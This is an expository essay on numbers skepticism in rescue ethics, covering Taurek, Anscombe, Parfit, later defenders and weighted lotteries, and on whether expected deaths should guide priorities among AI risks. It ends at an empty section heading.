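# Whether larger numbers of expected deaths should count for more in AI risk priorities

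## Rescue choices and expected deaths

Numbers skepticism is a position in moral philosophy about whom to rescue when you cannot rescue everyone. Suppose you can save only one of two separate groups, and every person in both groups faces the same loss. Most people think you ought to save the larger group. A numbers skeptic denies that you have a duty to save it because it is larger. Philosophers have debated this since the late 1960s, mostly using small invented examples in which every fact is certain. The debate matters for AI because people who set priorities among AI risks often rank them by expected deaths, and in doing so they assume that larger numbers count for more.

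### The drug case

*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot 1967) gives the standard example. Doctors are about to give a patient a massive dose of a scarce drug, without which the patient will die. Five more patients arrive, each of whom needs only a fifth of that dose to live. Foot thought that the drug should plainly go to the five, and asked why doctors may not, then, kill one person and make a serum from the body to save several others. She answered that withholding the drug from one patient is a choice between aiding one person and aiding five, whereas the killing would injure one person to aid others, and our duty not to injure people is generally stricter than our duty to help them.

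Ten years later, Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, challenged the step that Foot had treated as plain. He kept the drug and the six patients, and named the one who needs the whole supply David. At first the owner of the drug knows and likes David, while the other five are strangers; later, all six are strangers. Taurek concluded that the owner need not save the five in either version. If all were strangers, he would flip a coin to choose between David and the others, even if there were fifty others.

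The drug case tests the importance of numbers only if nothing else favors either side. Otsuka sets four conditions for this in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, where he calls the view "numbers skepticism". Innocent people face equally serious harms, and you can rescue either more of them or fewer. You can save them with almost no sacrifice. Nobody else would prevent the harm if you did nothing. All other things are equal.

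That last condition excludes facts that would make one patient's death worse for the rest of the world, such as David being on the verge of discovering a wonder drug. It also excludes special ties, since a parent, a doctor or someone who has made a promise may owe help to one person in particular. *Taurek's Three Arguments*, a set of university course notes, explains that these ties are excluded because they give someone a right to your help. Rights are a matter of justice, and Taurek is asking what benevolence requires toward people who have no such right. Foot's distinction also applies, because the members of whichever group the owner of the drug leaves out die of their illness, and the owner has injured no one.

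The person deciding who gets the drug also owns it. Taurek treated a coast guard captain with one evacuation ship as a different case, because the people in danger may each have an equal claim on the ship. A government spending public money on AI risks seems more like the captain than the drug's owner.

### What the skeptic denies

Otsuka distinguishes two kinds of choice that involve the same numbers. Suppose three people, A, B and C, are in danger. In a no-conflict case, you can save either A alone or both A and B, so saving the extra person takes nothing from A. In a conflict case, you can save either A alone or both B and C, so A dies if you save the other two. The skeptic agrees that you must save two people rather than one in the no-conflict case, but denies it in the conflict case.

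The skeptic denies only that you must save B and C because they are two and A is one. On the skeptic's view, you may still save B and C, and you have no duty to save A instead. Skeptics disagree about how you should choose. *Save the Five*, a paper written against Taurek, distinguishes between followers of Taurek who require a random choice between the groups and those who allow you to pick either.

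Otsuka's skeptic also keeps a large part of ordinary morality:

- If you can save one person or nobody, you must save the person.
- If you can save some people, or those same people and others as well, you must save them all.
- If one person will die and a different person will be paralyzed, and you can help only one of them, you must, other things being equal, prevent the death.

Taurek accepted less than this. He left out the option of helping nobody, but did not argue that it would be wrong. He also thought a bystander could permissibly save one person's arm and let another person die, which contradicts the last item on the list. And he avoided mixed cases, such as a choice between helping A, helping both A and B, or helping C, because he feared they would obscure his main argument. Otsuka warns that neither Taurek nor Elizabeth Anscombe, who had defended a similar view in 1967, need accept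 everything he attributes to the skeptic. An objection that works against Otsuka's skeptic may therefore not apply to Taurek.

### Claims and totals

The skeptic's denial rests on a view about how to compare what different people stand to lose. Curran (2025) explains the vocabulary in *Longtermism and aggregation*, though he mostly uses the word "complaint" instead of "claim". A person has a claim on your help if she would be better off under one of your options than under another, and the bigger the difference, the stronger her claim. Claims compete when you cannot satisfy them all.

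Pairwise comparison means weighing one person's claim against another's, one pair at a time. In the drug case, you would compare David's claim with that of each of the five in turn. A life is at stake on both sides each time, so none of the five has a stronger claim than David. Aggregation means combining different people's claims into a total that can outweigh a competing claim. Here, the five people's combined claims outweigh David's.

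Otsuka thinks that numbers skepticism follows if only the claims of individuals, taken one by one, decide whom you have a duty to help. The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon, who are also wary of adding up people's claims, have argued that a rescuer can still justify saving the larger group, but Otsuka thinks their argument fails.

Many people reject aggregation in some choices but would save the five without hesitation. Curran's example is a driverless train heading for an unconscious man on the track. A bystander can stop it, but doing so will make all the passengers late. It seems wrong to let the train kill him, however many passengers there are, even though enough small delays might add up to more harm than one death. That judgment concerns small losses set against a very large one, so a person can hold it and also think that enough serious losses outweigh a death, as in Curran's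 example of saving ten people from quadriplegia rather than one person from dying. Curran calls theories of this kind partially aggregative. They let claims add up only when each is strong enough relative to the claim on the other side. Numbers skepticism is harder to accept than the judgment about the train, because in the drug case each person on the larger side stands to lose as much as David does.

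### Expected deaths

In the drug case the owner knows who will die under each option. Decisions about dangerous technology are seldom like that, and risk analysts commonly summarize what could happen in a single number. To find the expected deaths from some danger, you list the possible outcomes, multiply the number of deaths in each by its probability, and add up the results. If outcome *i* has probability *pᵢ* and brings *dᵢ* deaths, then

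expected deaths = *p₁d₁* + *p₂d₂* + … + *pₙdₙ*

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), mathematicians have calculated expectation values since the 17th century, but risk analysts began calling such a value "the risk" with a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. This is now the word's standard technical meaning in many disciplines.

If a million people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from some danger, the expected number of deaths is 1,000,000 × 0.001, or 1,000. Very different situations can have the same expected number of deaths.

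| Danger to a million people | What can happen | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accidents, each independent of the others | Almost always between 900 and 1,100 deaths | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One event that kills everyone or no one | A 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths, otherwise none | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A fatal illness that 1,000 known people already have | 1,000 deaths | Certain death for 1,000 people, no risk for the rest | 1,000 |

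The word "expected" can mislead, because the expected number of deaths may not be a possible outcome. The single event has 1,000 expected deaths, but it will kill either nobody or a million people. The separate accidents will almost certainly kill close to 1,000. Yet from the point of view of any one member of the population, the two dangers are equally bad, since each brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The fatal illness differs from both because you could name the people who will die, and each of them has as much at stake as David.

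People who agree that numbers count still disagree about whether the spread of possible outcomes should matter in its own right. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, discuss the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's example of three environmental problems. The first brings a one in a million chance that 200 million people will die, the second a 50% chance that 400 people will die, and the third the certain death of 200. Each has 200 expected deaths. Sunstein would give priority to the first because he thinks losing 200 million people would do society far more than a million times the harm of losing 200. In most of the surveys that Rheinberger and Treich reviewed, by contrast, people choosing between such risks for others more often preferred to gamble on a large loss than to accept a smaller certain one. But the choices were hypothetical and most involved fewer than 1,000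 lives, so they are weak evidence about how anyone would or should treat a danger to a whole country.

Taurek's challenge applies to rules for using expected deaths, such as "choose the option with the fewest expected deaths". When the options protect different people, following that rule means choosing between them by comparing totals, and a numbers skeptic will want to know why the totals should settle the choice. Someone can calculate expected deaths without taking a side on that question, just as they can count the patients in the drug case.

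### Three quantities in arguments about AI

Curran applies the rule to AI with an example. A philanthropist called Arthur can pay for the treatment of ten patients, who will certainly die without it and almost certainly survive with it. Or he can fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one in a million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, and the research would cut that risk to five in ten million. This improves each citizen's chance of survival by one in two million, which across the population comes to 50 expected lives saved, compared with ten for the treatment. The research therefore does better on expected deaths, but each patient would gain far more from treatment than any citizen would from the research. And if the catastrophe would be a single event that kills everyone in the country, funding the research will in all likelihood save nobody.

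Arthur is weighing nearly certain deaths against expected deaths among people now alive. Arguments about AI often also include the lives that human extinction would prevent. If AI killed everyone, about eight billion people would die, and by some estimates 100 trillion or more others would never be born. Those others would not die, because they would never exist, so it is a mistake to add them to a count of deaths without further argument. It is not obvious that someone who never exists can have a claim. A person can consistently think that expected deaths among the living should guide policy and unborn generations should not be counted, or that both matter but need separate justifications.

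Writers on AI often conflate these quantities when they dispute whether to put present harms or future catastrophe first. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) report that many researchers and organizations identify "AI safety" with catastrophic risks from future systems and treat work on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal. They argue that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI belongs to the field, and that each project should compete on its merits. Most of the present harms they list are not deaths, so the dispute differs from the drug case. A numbers skeptic of Otsuka's kind can readily rank one person's life above another person's privacy, because the skeptic's distinctive doubt arises only when different numbers of people face similar losses.

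Much of the dispute is also about probability and evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that outside textbook cases with dice and coins, people almost never know the probabilities they act on, and that treating them as known is a simplification. The simplification is drastic for AI, which Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, names among the dangers for which we lack precise probabilities. Suppose two funders both believe that every life counts and that more lives count for more. One puts the chance that AI kills everyone now alive at 1 in 10, and the other at one in a million. Their estimates imply 800 million and 8,000 expected deaths respectively. They may also disagree about how far any given project would lower the risk, and no proof about the case of David and the five would narrow either disagreement.

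## The case that numbers do not count

Foot published the drug case in 1967 and took it as obvious that the doctors should save the five. Elizabeth Anscombe replied in the same issue of the *Oxford Review* with a two-page note, *Who is Wronged?*, in which she confessed to "a curious disagreement" on this point. Munoz-Dardé (2005) quotes the note at length in *The Distribution of Numbers and the Comprehensiveness of Reasons* and defends a view much like Anscombe's.

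Anscombe asked which patients would have a complaint against the doctor. If the doctor gives the drug to nobody, they all do, because the drug was there to meet a human need and the doctor wasted it. If the doctor gives the whole supply to the one patient who needs all of it, each of the other five can say that he needed the drug too. But none can say that the doctor owed it to him, since every patient could say the same, and there might have been nine of them. Anscombe thought each could claim at most that the drug should go to him rather than be wasted, and the doctor did not waste it. On this view the doctor has wronged none of the five, and Anscombe asked what injury the doctor has done if nobody has been wronged.

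One possible answer is that an act can be wrong without wronging any particular person. Many people would say this about burning the only copy of a great book. Letting five people die to save one might be wrong in a similar way, if five deaths are simply worse than one. Anscombe thought the numbers were an intelligible reason for saving the five, but she denied that you wrong anyone by not acting on them. Taurek, who learned of her note only after writing his own paper, went further and argued against the idea that five deaths are simply worse.

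### What David may do, and what you may do for him

Taurek started from a permission that he expected many readers to grant. If you own a drug that could save either David, whom you know and like, or five strangers, you may give it to David and let the five die. People who grant this often also believe that you would have to save the five if David were a stranger too. Taurek thought the two beliefs fit badly together, because other duties are not so easily overridden. If you had a contract to give the five the drug, liking David would not release you from it. An army doctor with five of the army's own soldiers to treat would not be permitted to give the drug they needed to a friend from another country instead. Taurek argued that if liking David is enough to cancel the duty to save five strangers, that duty must be feeble, and he doubted that it existed.

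Some people will reply that you would be wrong to save David. Taurek answered this objection with a case in which David owns the drug. He thought David would do nothing wrong by taking it. None of the five has a right to it, and they would be murderers if they took it from him by force. Taurek then claimed that anyone without special duties to the people involved may take David's side and do for him what he may do for himself. A duty to save the five would have to rest on ranking their survival above David's. David is free to reject that ranking, and Taurek did not see why you should have to accept it when David doesn't have to.

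Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, accepted that David may save himself but denied that anything follows about what you may do. Most people believe that we may favor ourselves, within limits. You may keep your own arm rather than save a stranger's life, but you may not let the stranger die to keep your umbrella. Parfit called such permissions agent-relative, because whom you may favor depends on who you are. David's permission lets him save himself. You may favor yourself too, but that permission does not apply here, because you are not one of the six patients and you lose nothing whichever group you save.

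Taurek's argument works only if David's permission to favor himself also covers saving anybody else. Parfit could think of no one else who believed both that we may favor ourselves and that the permission extends this far. He added that, on Taurek's view, you would have no duty to relieve one stranger's agony rather than another's minor pain. Taurek did allow that two losses can differ so much that even the person facing the smaller one ought to accept it to spare the other. In such cases, a bystander would also spare the person facing the greater loss. But he did not say how large the difference must be, and he thought the difference between losing an arm and losing a life was not large enough.

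Parfit treated friendship in the same way. If you love David, saving the five means a great loss to you, and most of us believe that morality does not demand every sacrifice. A contract you agreed to might bind you despite that loss, but it doesn't follow that a general duty to save strangers is equally strict. If David is only an acquaintance you prefer, you would lose little by saving the five, but it is much less clear that you may let them die for him. Taurek calls David a friend in some places and merely someone he knows and likes in others. His objection that the duty would be feeble is strongest when David is only an acquaintance, but in that case many people would sooner give up the permission to save David than the duty to save the five.

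Still, as Munoz-Dardé argues in Anscombe's defense, Parfit's replies here remove a reason for doubting the duty to save the five but don't show where that duty comes from. She accepts that Parfit may have a fair complaint about Taurek's argument from what we may do for our friends, but Anscombe had asked a different question, about who could complain when all the patients are strangers.

### Worse for whom?

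Suppose you try to persuade David to give up his drug by telling him that his death would be very bad, but five deaths would be far worse. Taurek imagined David asking, "Worse for whom?" It would be worse for David if he died, and worse for each of the five if they died and David lived. Taurek accepted these judgments, but he could not see how one outcome could be worse without being worse for some person or group, or relative to some purpose.

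Taurek argued that I can say an outcome is worse for you without preferring that it be avoided. But calling it worse, period, implies that everyone ought to prefer the alternative and that anyone who does not has a moral shortcoming. David prefers to live while the five die, and Taurek did not think him morally deficient for it. So Taurek refused to say that the deaths of the five would be worse in this impersonal sense. Without that judgment, he saw no reason to favor either side when all six are strangers to him.

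Parfit argued that Taurek must take one of two positions. The first is that no outcome is ever simply worse than another. But if the only moral reason to prevent something, special obligations aside, is that it would be a worse outcome, then we would have no such reason to prevent anything, even what is worse for everyone. The second is that some outcomes are worse than others, but five deaths are not worse than one. Taurek would then have to rely on the claim about moral deficiency. Parfit rejected that claim because a person can prefer the worse of two outcomes without being morally deficient if the better one would demand too great a sacrifice. David, for example, could admit that the deaths of five people would be worse than his own and still want to live.

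Taurek can answer the first half of this. He helped people because of what each would lose, not to produce better outcomes, and that is a reason to save everyone if you can. The second half is a stronger objection, since it is easy to imagine someone in David's position saying exactly what Parfit described. Taurek's readers can therefore agree that David's preference is blameless and still think that five deaths are worse.

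### Losses that nobody suffers

Taurek's other reason for refusing to call the five deaths worse was that he could make no sense of adding them up. He asked his reader to imagine being able to accept a severe pain to spare him a lesser one, and he thought it would be contemptible of him to ask for this. He then imagined a crowd of strangers who would each be spared a lesser pain. No one in the crowd could give the reader a good reason to suffer more so that he could suffer less, and Taurek concluded that the crowd as a whole could not either. However many people have minor headaches, their pains do not add up to anyone having a migraine. In the same way, if five people die, each loses one life, and nobody suffers a loss five times as great.

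He contrasted this with how we treat valuable objects. If a fire threatened six objects that he valued equally, and he could save either the five in one room or the one in another, he would save the five, because together they would be worth five times as much to him. But when a person might die, he considered how terrible the death would be for that person, and it would be no more terrible for that person if four other people died as well.

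Parfit thought that Taurek had misdescribed his opponents. People who add up suffering believe that fifty headaches might together be as bad as a migraine, not that they are the same thing as one. You might decide that you would suffer more from fifty headaches over your life than from a single migraine. Parfit argued that "more suffering" means the same thing when fifty people have one headache each. He also found Taurek's assumption in *The Problem of Pain*, where C. S. Lewis wrote that there is no such thing as a sum of suffering because no one suffers it. If a sum of suffering has to be felt by one person, Parfit asked, why not require that it be felt at one moment? A year of pain would then involve no more suffering than the worst moment in it.

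After this, it is hard to deny that more people in pain means more pain, but Taurek may not need to deny it. If you have all fifty headaches yourself, they are worse for you than the migraine, but if fifty people have one each, the headaches are not worse than the migraine for anyone. Parfit saw that Taurek might be making a moral claim of this kind, that pains in different lives cannot together make an outcome worse. He took this to imply that harm to one person is just as bad as equal harm to each of a million, and apart from Lewis he could think of no one who believed it.

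Many people accept that we should spare one person a great harm rather than spare any number of people much smaller ones, and Taurek presented his view as a natural extension of this belief. Parfit suggested that people who accept it may really be giving priority to whoever would be worst off. Imagine you can save one person with arthritis from going blind, or save any number of blind people from getting arthritis. Blindness is the greater harm, but the person with arthritis would not end up worse off than the others, because anyone you fail to help will have both conditions. If you would help the blind people in this case, you do not believe that a much greater harm to one person always comes first.

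In his other example, many people spent yesterday in agony, while one person had a day of minor pain. You can now spare that one person a day of agony, or spare each of the many a day of minor pain. Anyone you don't help will have had a day of agony and a day of minor pain. Without help, the one would be no worse off than each of the many would be, so the principle of helping the worst off gives you no reason to choose him. Someone who would still spare him the agony, however many others there are, needs a different explanation. Taurek could offer his, but Parfit thought there was another. The strength of a person's claim need not match the badness of the outcome, so we might have to prevent one agony rather than many slight pains even if the slight pains would be worse in total. This explanation leaves room for counting people who face *equal* harms.

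### The coin

The argument so far is that you need not save the five. When all six patients are strangers, Taurek would toss a coin, giving each of them an even chance of survival. He thought this would best express his equal concern for them, and he asked who could complain. He would do the same with fifty against one, since he could not see "how or why the mere addition of numbers should change anything".

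Many philosophers have taken Taurek to mean that you *must* toss a coin. Doggett opens *What Would Taurek Do?* (2014) with several examples of this reading. Lang and Lawlor argue in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism* (2016) that Taurek's position is weaker than a duty to give everyone the greatest equal chance, and Daniel Muñoz notes in *Each Counts for One* (2024) that Taurek reports only what he *would* do. Taurek's argument about friendship also supports the weaker reading. He thought you could give the drug to David simply because you liked him. If you had a duty to toss a coin, liking David would release you from it, and Taurek had already argued that a duty so easily set aside is probably not a duty.

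Taurek claimed that a policy of saving the larger group fails to show equal concern, and he compared it to giving priority to people with high IQs. Muñoz finds this unconvincing. If two people in danger trade places, a policy of saving the larger group still treats the two groups as it did before, whereas a policy that favors high IQs may not. But a policy that permits saving either group passes the same test, so Muñoz concludes that equality by itself does not settle whether numbers should count. Some philosophers would give people chances through a lottery that favors the larger group instead of a coin toss.

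### Saving either side without a coin

Taurek's reply to Parfit was not published until 2021. By then, three other philosophers had argued that it is permissible to save the smaller group without tossing a coin first. Their arguments do not rely on the premises Parfit had attacked.

Munoz-Dardé's defense depends on a distinction between two kinds of reason. A conclusive reason, once you take it into account, settles what you must do. A merely intelligible reason makes sense of your choice without requiring it. If you save two people rather than one because there are two of them, others can understand why, even if they would have chosen differently. If you save them because they are rich and the one is poor, you act on a bad reason and do wrong. In the drug case, she holds, there is the same conclusive reason on each side, that a human being needs help, so you must save someone. She denies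 that having more people on one side gives you a stronger reason that you must obey.

Munoz-Dardé's opponents will say that if there is some reason to save the extra person and no matching reason on the other side, you have to act on it. She answers that reasons do not generally work like this. Someone who feels like eating a peach, has no reason not to, and still leaves it is not irrational. The comparison is not very convincing, because no lives are at stake in the peach case. But she also argues that calling the reason to save more people a *moral* reason, and inferring that you must act on it, assumes the duty her opponents have to establish. She rejects a duty to toss a coin on similar grounds, because that duty would also need a defense.

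In *Saving the Few*, Doggett tries to show that we already accept permissions of this kind. In his example, two people will die without your medicine, and you have enough to save only one. If saved, Joyful will have a far happier life than she has had until now, while Bored will continue a dull life that is still worth living. Doggett finds it obvious that you may save Bored, even though saving Joyful would do much more good. He thinks you may still save Bored if Joyful needs slightly less medicine than Bored does, so that saving her would leave enough to save the finger of a third person, Pinky.

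He uses this second case, which he calls Finger, to test explanations of why you would have to save two people rather than one. Parfit's explanation was that saving two has the better outcome, but saving Joyful and Pinky also has a much better outcome, and Doggett thinks you need not do it. Other philosophers have proposed that you should satisfy as many people's claims as you can, and saving Joyful and Pinky does that too. Doggett argues that if neither fact creates a duty in Finger, neither can explain a duty to save two lives rather than one.

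The obvious difference is that the third person in the drug case stands to lose a life, and Pinky only a finger. Doggett agrees that this looks important, but he wants an explanation of *why* it creates a duty, and thinks it would be surprising if we could say nothing more than that you must save more lives. It is wrong to watch television while someone dies, or to save one person when you could as easily save that person and another, partly because you mistreat somebody. Like Anscombe, Doggett cannot find anyone you mistreat by saving the smaller group.

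The argument depends on the judgment that you may save Bored, and Doggett admits that he can say little to someone who rejects it. A reader who is sure that you must save two lives rather than one could reason in the opposite direction and conclude that you must save Joyful and Pinky. Doggett, like nearly everyone, finds the permission to save the few "lunatic", but he finds it no less lunatic to deny that you may save Bored. He makes the same judgment when lives differ in length. If one child would live ten more years and another twenty, he thinks you may save the first, because ten years is all that child can have.

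Taurek reasoned from what you may do for someone close to you to what you may do for a stranger, and Parfit questioned that step. Kieran Setiya offered an argument for it in *Love and the Value of a Life* (2014), using the example of a man who saves his wife from drowning. Part of loving her is being disposed to give her needs special weight. Setiya argued that another person's humanity is reason enough to love them, even without admirable qualities or shared history. If so, it can be rational to have the same disposition toward any human being, and someone may act on it to save one stranger when he could have saved three.

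This would give Taurek the reason he had lacked to think that we may favor people other than ourselves and those close to us. But it depends on Setiya's account of love, and the natural objection is that the husband puts his wife first because she is *his wife*. A stranger who gave her the same priority would have no such history to explain it. Setiya replied with a version of the David case, in which you see three anonymous faces on one side and David's familiar face on the other. He thought that in saving David you respond to something you could find in anyone, and that knowing him does not create the reason to save him.

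These defenders disagree about whether you have any reason to prefer the larger group. Taurek said that he had "absolutely no reason" to favor it when all six were strangers. Munoz-Dardé thinks Taurek was wrong to say that the numbers *should not* count, because a person may intelligibly act on them. Doggett grants, for the sake of argument, that saving more people is better, but denies that you must do what is better here. Setiya allowed that it may be rational to save more people just because they are more. Muñoz notes that Setiya also thought a stranger who gave everyone's interests equal weight would do so. Someone persuaded by any of these later defenses could therefore save the larger group every time without inconsistency, as long as they did not blame people who don't.

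### A million against one

Taurek's view is easier to accept when the choice is between saving two people and saving one than when it is between a million and one. John Sanders considers a choice between saving ten billion people and saving one. On Taurek's approach, unless you have some special reason for concern about one side, you should give everyone a fifty-fifty chance. Many people think this is enough to refute the view.

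Taurek said he would toss a coin to decide between saving one person and saving fifty, and his premises commit him to doing the same for a million. If nobody suffers the sum of five people's losses, nobody suffers the sum of a million people's losses either. He could make an exception for some public rescuers, because he accepted that they may have to follow a policy that the people at risk would have agreed to in advance. The exception would not cover a private person who owns the only boat, because that person would have no such policy to follow.

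Munoz-Dardé concedes that it looks "seriously fanatical" to permit saving one person rather than a billion. But she asks why her opponents need such a large number. The choice between saving one person and saving two already isolates the difference in numbers, and she thinks that if this difference mattered in itself, we should be able to see it there. She suspects that we are reacting to something else in the larger cases.

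She suggests that each of us can demand only a reasonable share of scarce resources, even to stay alive. She compares two cases. In one, taken from T. M. Scanlon, a man is trapped in severe pain in a television station's transmitter room, and freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match. Most of us would free him even if a hundred million people were watching. In the other, a disease kills one teenager in a hundred million, and finding a cure would require spending everything that now goes to education, the arts and the humanities. Most of us would hesitate. The ratio of people is about the same in both cases, so she argues that it cannot explain why we react differently. On her account, the teenager's misfortune is as bad as any, but he would be asking too much of everybody else. She offers no formula for how much is too much, and doubts that there is one.

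She has another explanation for smaller differences. If a landslide traps one miner in one cave and a hundred in another, and rescuers have time to reach only one cave, going to the single miner seems irresponsible. Her explanation is that a real rescue can fail, and rescuers who go to the hundred have a better chance of getting at least one person out. If the caves held forty-one and sixty miners, she thinks the rescuers would be more likely to justify their choice by how easy each cave was to reach.

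These explanations may well account for part of what we feel, but neither covers the following case. Suppose one person is stranded on one island and a million on another, and an enormous ship can make only one voyage, which is certain to save everyone on the island it reaches. The one person asks for the same voyage as the million do, so he is not demanding an unreasonable share of anything, and there is no risk of saving nobody. Most people would still think it monstrous to sail to the one. Munoz-Dardé could say that our intuitions about such a strange case are unreliable, since we cannot put aside what we know about real rescues. But if she trusts her judgment about the equally artificial choice between saving one and saving two, it is not clear why she should distrust this judgment.

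Doggett concludes that you can "generally" save the few, which sets no limit on the size of the larger group. But his analogy supports this conclusion less well as that group grows. In Finger, the equivalent of choosing between one life and a million would be choosing between saving Bored and saving both Joyful and the fingers of 999,999 other people. A reader who accepted saving Bored when one finger would be lost may not accept it when nearly a million would be.

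Setiya argued only that giving priority to one person can be rational. He did not rule out circumstances in which the total good at stake would make it wrong to save the one. Muñoz also mentions moderate versions of Taurek's view, on which numbers count only when the difference between the groups is big, much as some votes require a two-thirds majority. A moderate skeptic can permit you to save one person rather than two and still require you to save a million rather than one. This fits most people's reactions better than Taurek's coin flip does, but it gives up his reason for permitting you to save the smaller group. If a million deaths can outweigh one, then losses to different people do combine, and the moderate skeptic has to explain why they create a duty only when there are very many of them.

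## Equal chances and weighted lotteries

A moderate skeptic has to say how big the difference between two groups must be before it creates a duty. Philosophers who favor weighted lotteries do not need such a threshold, because they would give the larger group a better but not certain chance of rescue whatever the difference in size. Taurek's coin toss, which he thought best expressed equal concern, gives both groups the same chance.

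The philosopher John Broome has given an influential reason for choosing at random. He holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims call for equal satisfaction. If two patients need the same kidney, you cannot satisfy both, but you can hold a lottery to give each an equal chance of getting it. Broome calls this chance "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". Walden (2014) explains in *The Aid That Leaves Something to Chance* that Broome considers fairness one reason among others, often outweighed by the good of rescuing more people. Someone can therefore accept Broome's case for lotteries and still save the five without holding one.

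### A coin, a lottery or the larger group

In the drug case, you could toss a coin between David and the five. You could hold a proportional lottery, which would give David a one-in-six chance and the five a five-in-six chance. Or you could save the five outright.

| Procedure | David's chance | Chance of each of the five | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Proportional lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | About 4.33 |
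| Save the five | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The proportional lottery gives the one person a 1/6 chance of being saved and the five a 5/6 chance, so the expected number saved is (1/6 × 1) + (5/6 × 5), or about 4.33. That is two-thirds of a life fewer than saving the five outright. The coin toss saves an expected three people, which is two fewer.

With a million people on the other side, the gap between the coin and the proportional lottery becomes enormous.

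| Procedure | Chance of the one | Chance of each of the million | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | About 500,000 |
| Proportional lottery | 1 in 1,000,001 | 1,000,000 in 1,000,001 | About 999,999 |
| Save the million | 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

With one person on one side and a million on the other, the proportional lottery almost always saves the million. It avoids the most shocking result of Taurek's coin toss, but only by reducing the one person's chance almost to nothing. If the smaller group has *m* members and the larger has *n*, the lottery saves *m*(*n* − *m*)/(*m* + *n*) fewer lives in expectation than saving the larger group would. This loss is always less than one life when the smaller group is a single person, but it is much greater when both groups are large. If a government used the lottery to choose between populations of 400,000 and a million,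 it would save about 171,000 fewer people in expectation than if it saved the larger group. With a coin toss, it would save 300,000 fewer.

One reason to prefer a proportional lottery to a coin toss is that each additional person affects the chances. Suppose you are about to toss a coin to decide which of two people to save when you notice a third beside one of them. If you toss the coin anyway, her presence makes no difference to what you do, and Kamm and Scanlon have objected that this fails to treat her as equally important. Adams (2020), in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, shows that a similar complaint can be made against always saving the larger group. If you can save either three people or one, and a second person joins the one, you will still save the three. In a proportional lottery, his arrival raises his group's chance from 1/4 to 2/5. But being counted in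 this way is not always in a person's interest, since each of the three would rather have a certain rescue than a 3/5 chance of one.

### Drawing a person instead of a group

Jens Timmermann proposed an "individualist lottery" in 2004. In the drug case, you would draw one of the six patients' names from a hat. If you draw David, he gets the drug. If you draw one of the five, she gets her dose, and you must also save the other four because you can do so without taking anything from her. David's chance is 1/6 and everyone else's is 5/6, as in the proportional lottery.

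The two lotteries have different justifications. Kamm, who has also argued for saving the larger group outright, described a procedure of proportional chances in which everyone starts with an equal chance and people who can survive together pool theirs. The group of five gets a 5/6 chance because five people have contributed to it. In Timmermann's lottery, each patient keeps a separate 1/6 chance of winning. If one of the five wins, saving the other four doesn't conflict with saving the winner, and even a numbers skeptic agrees that you must save them too. Timmermann could therefore claim that his lottery takes each person into account without weighing the size of the groups.

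The philosopher Iwao Hirose objected that you could equally well draw the name of someone to abandon. If that person's companions had to die with her, David would survive unless you drew his own name, a chance of 5/6. Ben Saunders, who defends weighted lotteries, replied that her companions need not die with her. He proposed that you keep drawing names until you can save everyone who remains. In the drug case, David would get the drug only if you drew the other five names before his, a chance of 1/6. If you drew his name sooner, you could save whoever was left, and it would be pointless not to save those of the five whose names you had already drawn.

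*Spinning the Wheel or Tossing a Coin?* (2011) argues that people who do not judge acts only by their consequences should find the defenses of the individualist lottery implausible once they set aside the benefit of saving more lives. The paper holds that such people should toss a coin if they must use chance at all, but that they usually have reason to save the larger group straightaway.

Timmermann thought that his lottery and the proportional one were equivalent in practice. Adams disagrees, and imagines a swimmer, John, who sees one person stranded on one rock and two on another. John holds a proportional lottery, the single person wins, and he sets off. Then he notices a third person on the second rock, so he holds a new lottery with chances of 1/4 and 3/4. The second rock wins, and he turns around. Then he notices one more person on each rock. The numbers are now two and four, the same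 proportions as in his first lottery, so that lottery was fair after all, and the first rock won it. If John has to respect its result, he must turn around again. Adams argues that adding one person with an equal claim to each side cannot reverse what John ought to do.

A defender of proportional lotteries could tell John to hold a new lottery whenever he finds another person. Adams replies that this abandons the idea behind proportional lotteries, since both groups have already had the right chance. Anyone who objects that the newly discovered people were not in the first draw should prefer Timmermann's version, in which every person needs a ticket.

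### What a losing ticket is worth

All of these lotteries offer David a chance of getting the drug instead of the drug itself. Henning argues in *From Choice to Chance?* that a chance of rescue is not any kind of share in being rescued, even in the simplest case, where you can save only one of two people and most defenders of lotteries think you must toss a coin.

Henning compares chances to can openers. Suppose several hungry people want one can of food. If you hand out openers before deciding who gets the can, each person should want an opener. But nobody would be worse off if you chose the winner first and gave only that person an opener along with the can, because an opener is useless to the others without the can. Similarly, a chance may be worth wanting only because of what it might lead to.

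In his other example, a rescuer will choose between you and someone else either by tossing a fair coin or by saving the person whose name she wrote on a piece of paper earlier. You think either name is equally likely. Your prospects look the same under both methods, and Henning sees no reason to pay anything for the coin toss. If a fair chance were a benefit in its own right, you might even have reason to want the coin toss when you thought your own name was slightly more likely to be on the paper, which Henning calls a "nonsense possibility". If you lose, you are also no better off for having had a chance.

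This is a strong objection to Broome's idea of surrogate satisfaction, but people also defend lotteries as fair procedures. A rescuer who chooses on a whim may favor people who resemble her, and tossing a coin prevents that. Henning considers this argument separately and accepts that lotteries can be useful, but he does not think it establishes a duty to hold one. Preventing favoritism is also a poor reason to choose a weighted lottery over saving the larger group, because always saving the larger group prevents favoritism too.

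Walden argues that the way people ended up in their groups may already count as a lottery. Suppose three people are on one island and two on another, and the rescuer knows nothing else about them. As far as she can tell before looking more closely, each of the five had a 3/5 chance of ending up on the more crowded island. If a fair lottery would satisfy her, he thinks, she can treat their arrival on the islands as one and save the three. This seems right for survivors of a single shipwreck. But Saunders had described a fisherman who always goes out alone, in waters where other people sail only in groups. He never had a real chance of being in the larger group, even if the rescuer doesn't know that.

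### The people a lottery leaves to die

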